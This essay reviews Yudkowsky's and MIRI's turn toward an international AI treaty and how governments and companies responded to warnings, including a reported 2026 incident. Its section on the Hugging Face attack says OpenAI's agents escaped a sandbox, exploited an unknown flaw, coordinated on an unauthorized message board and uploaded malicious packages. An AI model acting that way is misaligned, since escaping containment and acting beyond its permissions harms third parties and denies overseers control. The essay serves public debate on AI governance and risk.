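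Pessimism about cooperation can also be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible will not try it. Yudkowsky had conceded this in the preface to an earlier dialogue, after the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch reminded him of it. This matters more for governments than for alignment, since expecting to fail at a technical problem does not make it harder. As with the researchers and their publishing standard, an essay that lowers people's trust in one another makes joint action less likely. Yudkowsky's defence was that he had tried for years not to alarm people and it had not helped.

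### The turn to governments

At that time Yudkowsky had little faith in politics. In 2021 he mentioned a fictional world he had invented that had shut down progress in computing, and said that "Earth was never going to go down that route." When a commenter on the dignity post argued for policy, Yudkowsky suggested first trying to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought this would be much easier than stopping AGI, and that the optimists would learn something if they failed.

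In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had not signed the letter because he thought its proposal was too weak. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would track every GPU (the specialized chip that trains AI), shut down the large clusters, and lower the legal limit on computing power as algorithms improved. They should also "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. He drew hope from hearing that people outside the industry, on first learning of the danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI.

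MIRI also changed direction. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably come before research, because MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and because the public and officials had reacted more sensibly than it expected. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had opened a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still called its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, expecting more from persuading laboratories and scientific advisers than from regulation in the next one to three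 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the halt to make humans more intelligent, for example by uploading minds to computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter people rather than to people as they are now. One commenter thought that this was many decades away. If so, governments would have to maintain the ban for decades, which is much more to ask of them than signing it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares again asked for an international ban, and proposed that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several courses governments could take and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except building an off switch and halting AI development. In another MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the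 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed terms that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

### Why only law

In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He proposes a treaty to gather the specialized chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centers, which could operate only under international supervision. He admits that this relies on force, as every law does. But people can avoid a law's force, unlike a stranger's firebomb, by learning what the law requires and obeying it.

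He also argues that individual violence would not work. If Demis Hassabis decided to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If one government ruined an AI company, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would only mean that everyone dies slightly later, whereas preventing one coal plant does keep some carbon dioxide out of the air. A national ban would also fail, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people anywhere.

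This is hard to reconcile with the dignity post, which counted small improvements. By that measure, a slight delay might be worth a fraction of a bit of dignity, so his argument also depends on his other claim, that violence loses a movement the sympathy of the public and politicians. He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent ones do not work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another suspected that the statistics are biased, since violent movements that win can hide or justify what they did. The evidence that violence fails therefore looks stronger than the evidence that it backfires, though even a small loss of support could outweigh a delay of a few weeks.

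### Enforcement and war

The threat of airstrikes drew the most criticism. Readers discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan includes attacking countries that never signed the treaty, which goes beyond enforcing it. His defenders answered that members of the Biological Weapons Convention might also act against an outsider, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. One reader noted that Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. But Israel has nuclear weapons, and Iraq and Syria did not. Another critic called the plan reasonable for someone 99% sure of doom but "absolutely insane" for someone less than 20% sure, since bombing Chinese data centers could start a nuclear war.

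I don't think the disagreement is mainly about that percentage. Threatening force would be worth a good deal of danger if it removed a 20% chance of extinction. But airstrikes can't force China or the United States to obey a ban it rejects, so the plan works only if both want it. Yudkowsky's 2026 example assumes they do. In it, North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a secret data center, and the United States and China together warn it to shut the data center down or lose it to conventional weapons. He wants the warning to be blunt because wars have started when a leader misread a vague one, as he thinks Hitler did over Poland in 1939. He doubts North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk.

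A country might also cheat in secret by signing, using the pause to build chip factories, and then racing ahead. International supervision should make that harder, but inspectors would have to keep finding hidden chips for as long as the ban lasted. Yudkowsky compares the task to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which many people in the 1940s and 1950s thought would require a world dictatorship. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that the research organization FAR.AI published, a speaker explained that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also gave other countries access to nuclear power in return. The speaker warned the audience not to treat the proposed AI treaty as a normal one.

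### Asking an incompetent civilization for a treaty

Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky does not contradict himself when he calls civilization incompetent and then asks it for one of the most demanding treaties in history. The 2022 list already made an exception to its deadline for a worldwide halt in both hardware and software, so he never said a treaty would be useless if governments agreed to one. He thought they would not agree. When somebody later brought up his old remarks, he replied that he was still no great optimist about policy: "There is just nothing else left." If alignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in time and a treaty has a 1 in 100 chance, people should work on the treaty and still expect to fail.

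A halt also requires a different kind of competence than alignment does. Governments need only agree that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, whereas to align one, people must solve a scientific problem and recognize the right answer before they can test it safely. The treaty resembles the all-or-nothing pledge from the 2017 book.

Whether such a pledge would last depends on what governments believe. If they all think that superintelligence would kill whoever built it, nobody gains by cheating, and the pledge should hold, as the better publishing standard would. But if one government thinks it could control a superintelligence and rule with it, that government has a reason to cheat, and the others face a prisoner's dilemma with it. That is why Yudkowsky insists that the technology "can have no true owner". Enforcement has little chance of working unless governments accept his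 view of alignment, or something near it.

A harder problem for Yudkowsky is that any evidence for the treaty weakens his case about institutions. In 2026 he described telling some politicians that a national ban on new data centers would not protect anyone from AI built abroad. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had an effect, and admitted that politicians are sometimes far more sensible than he had once believed. One amended proposal is weak evidence, but his earlier account gave little reason to expect such a correction.

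He also cites surveys in which most people think superintelligence is a bad idea. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply from the same month, points to popular reforms that stall in Congress anyway. His own 2017 theory predicts this, because a politician who agrees with the voters may still gain nothing by acting first.

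## How governments and companies have responded to warnings

People who want a treaty often hope that a "warning shot" will push politicians into one. They mean a frightening incident in which AI does real harm but people survive and can respond. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted years ago that a warning shot would not be enough. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, and the months since then are the best test of that prediction so far.

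### Smoke in the room

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room while smoke poured in. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. If students in these groups had responded as often as students who were alone, somebody would have responded in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³) instead of 38%.

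Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each student acts calm while checking the others, who are also acting calm. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will be able to argue about every sign until very near the end. Even the people doing the work misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI surely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One predicted that programs then scoring 50–60% on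 a test of what pronouns refer to would not reach 80–90%, and within months a paper reported about 70%.

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted the essay's claim that people who wait for a clear signal will at best act too late to help much, and on average will do nothing until it is essentially over. A commenter pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so a society that practised might respond to a weaker signal.

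### COVID as a practice run

Soares thinks governments would fail even if they were alarmed. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalls telling fellow effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can) to treat pandemic policy as a rehearsal for AI. Governments kept funding gain-of-function research on pathogens after COVID-19 had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. That research had no large industry behind it, only what Soares describes as half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool. Soares expected governments to do worse on AI, because it has enormous profits behind it and the argument against it is more abstract.

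His readers disagreed about how much one case can prove. One listed times when governments did act: they responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, fixed the Y2K computer bug, secured Soviet weapons, and tracked asteroids. In some of these cases, they acted before anything had gone wrong. A defender of Soares replied that AGI is harder than any of these problems, so matching the best past performance would not be enough. Another reader had worked on British pandemic policy and found it easy to influence.

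Policy on gain-of-function research, Soares's main example, has also changed since he wrote. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in countries such as China and paused it in the United States until officials wrote new rules. Although the order came five years after the pandemic began and falls far short of a global ban, it is at least a partial response.

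### Late but real

The rival prediction is that governments act late but effectively once a danger is visible. The treaty on the ozone layer is probably the best precedent. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits those gases, 28 months later. Governments responded faster to the danger of nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except underground ones in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

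Neither the test ban treaty nor the ozone treaty came from a shock alone. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they had finished a framework agreement on ozone two months before anyone published news of the ozone hole. This supports the argument in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event moves only people who have already worked out what it would mean. The paper also argues that several earlier AI warnings failed because even the experts could not agree on what was happening.

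AI is also a harder case than the gases or nuclear weapons. Manufacturers could replace the gases. In a passage that Soares's defender quoted, Yudkowsky notes that uranium is scarce, that centrifuges are hard to build, and that the great powers did not want bombs to spread. He compares AGI to imaginary bombs that produce gold but ignite the atmosphere if anyone increases the output past an unpredictable point.

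Still, the two treaties suggest how long to wait before deciding that governments have failed. By early December 2026, the public had known about the OpenAI incident for less than five months, so it was too soon to treat the lack of a treaty as evidence against the optimists' view.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models for people to download. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face using a previously unknown flaw. No employee had told the models to do this, and none knew about it for several days.

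According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admits in its own report that it noticed models escaping the sandbox in late May and let the test continue. This is close to the scenario in Yudkowsky's dignity post, where a company sees evidence of deception and carries on. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in late July and published a full technical account only on 26 August, three months after the first signs.

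In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first treated the attack as a security problem and later understood that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as the technical account. Two METR staff members and a contractor from another safety group, Redwood Research, examined how the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorized.

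Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's agents traced as the power to check spreads*, outside researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to a public software library in May. The company had not disclosed the uploads.

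By then OpenAI was calling the attack a "warning shot" to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. In the smoke experiment, the students kept quiet because they feared looking foolish. OpenAI, which was responsible for the incident, announced it, although slowly, so embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation for what governments did next.

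The industry's first joint response was a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed it within days of the news. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not. Perrigo notes that many people think these models are only three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and that users can sometimes remove their safeguards. The companies did respond to the danger by forming an alliance to build open-source defence tools, but they also opposed a ban, one of the most obvious legal limits, before anyone had imposed it.

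Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI and asked instead for complete records of the models' activity and $100 million of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Constantin reports that the EU's rules might not cover the model that OpenAI blames, which the company had used only internally.

Reports also conflict on whether OpenAI still has its Preparedness team, which assessed the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July (relayed in Dent 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI answered that the team still exists (reported in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team: what changed, and what is disputed*). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI disbanded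 the team in the same month as the attack. That would fit the pessimists' case, but it would be weak evidence of how the company responds to warnings, because OpenAI could have planned the reorganization before anyone knew of the attack.

### From alarm to statements

Within a single week in September, several AI researchers and executives voiced fears that AI could kill everyone in the next decade, according to an editor's note to Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. On 16 September, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that these warnings demanded urgent work on international law.

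This is a problem for the fire alarm essay, because people could now talk about the danger without much risk of embarrassment. It also seems to count against a prediction market forecast that a commenter cited under Soares's 2022 essay. The forecast was a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the signs might become blatant only shortly before the end, and that some experts would still disagree even then. Some experts do still disagree. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) describes staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who called the extinction warnings vague. The September warnings are therefore consistent with his prediction if superintelligence is close, but the prediction will look wrong if there turn out to be ten more years in which to act.

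The alarm led to official statements at the UN General Assembly later that month. A UN-backed scientific panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day. On 23 September Delangue and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, describes and welcomes these statements in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), but says that licences, liability, and a halt to AI that improves itself are missing.

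Two months from disclosure to a joint declaration is fast for diplomacy, but the declaration has the support of about one in nine UN members and does not restrict what anyone may train. Some Canadian parliamentarians have backed a statement on superintelligence, which likewise changes no law. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) describes asking a policy summit in Ottawa on 24 November for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also points to an open letter in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks employees of the leading AI companies to consider leaving.

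### Slowing down and the law

An agreement among companies to slow down together would resemble the all-or-nothing pledge in Yudkowsky's 2017 book. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

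The plaintiffs may lose, but their lawsuit still makes cooperating riskier. The law they are using serves a good purpose in other industries, which makes this the kind of trap the 2017 theory describes. The government could reduce the risk without passing a new law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

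President Trump's position on AI changed considerably in two months. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Eight days later, at the UN, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 4 October he created a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By early November he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

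The shift from "hoax" to a task force took less than three weeks, which shows that warnings can reach the White House. Soares claimed that governments would not respond sensibly to a warning shot, not that they would ignore one, and a task force combined with opposition to regulation is close to what he expected. For the optimists to be right, the task force has to lead to a rule.

The US government can move faster when the danger is concrete and engineers know the remedy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that three federal bodies issued a joint statement about recent advances in breaking codes and computer security. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. But stronger encryption protects whoever adopts it, whereas a company that is alone in stopping AI training loses ground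 to its rivals.

### Is there time to be late?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the year since their book appeared. They note that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January, but much of their chronology concerns how slowly the truth came out about events at OpenAI. Agents began to break loose there in May, the company came "kinda-sorta clean" at the end of July, and the public learned in August that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Despite the extra attention, Soares in October put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

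In 2022 Christiano thought Yudkowsky was too sure that governments would fail, but he has since become much more worried that time is short. He recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. He doubts that current governance could notice things going wrong and respond properly. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence and a later pause would be useless. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the chance of disaster is 50% if developers instead press ahead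 as fast as they can.

If superintelligence arrives soon, governments could respond as well as the optimists expect and still act too late. Counting from July 2026, a treaty that took as long as the test ban would arrive in May 2027, and one that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would arrive in November 2028. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody intervenes. He therefore advises campaigners to try to influence the companies themselves and California. He would lobby the federal government for a pause only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack, so he effectively agrees with Soares about warning shots of the size seen so far.

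The pseudonymous writer Fresh Frier is more optimistic about governments than Yudkowsky is. In *Fresh Frier's Shortform* (2026), the writer gives about a 70% chance that they will avert most of the short-term risk within three years, arguing that voters like AI safety laws, that a ban on self-improving AI is easy to defend, and that the industry's lobbyists are weaker after the Hugging Face attack and the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections. The writer admits that most people in AI safety seem to disagree, and also says that few voters care much about the subject, which makes the popularity of safety laws weaker evidence that governments will act.

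Hopes for a global pause predate the attack. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, dates their rise to about 2023, when ChatGPT got the general public's attention, and thinks some campaigners are now too confident. He wants them to keep a backup plan in which the more careful companies use whatever lead they have to work on alignment. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot. In the debate that introduces Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AI will surpass every human expert, but both think the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need a treaty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, was thankful in late November that more people were joining the effort, and wrote that humanity did not yet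 seem doomed.

### Pinker's objection

Unlike all of these people, the psychologist Steven Pinker does not assume that the danger calls for a drastic response. If he is right, the slowness of governments does not show incompetence. In a September letter, he argued that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He wrote that any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

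In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his case does not depend on anything so grand. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He reminded Pinker of a 2022 debate about a model that could not add one trophy to two. Pinker had guessed that larger models would not fix such failures, but GPT-4 did. Alexander also cited studies finding that animals good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and he sees the same pattern across generations of AI.

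In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and mocks a scenario, co-written by Alexander, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has the stronger argument about progress, since Pinker's doubts about what the next models could do have held up poorly. But a more capable AI need not want to kill anyone, and someone can accept everything Alexander says about GPT-9 without accepting his one in five to one in three chance of extinction. A person who shares Pinker's doubts about extinction could still want strict rules on testing and disclosure after Hugging Face. Governments have fallen short of even that lower standard, since they have so far mostly issued statements.
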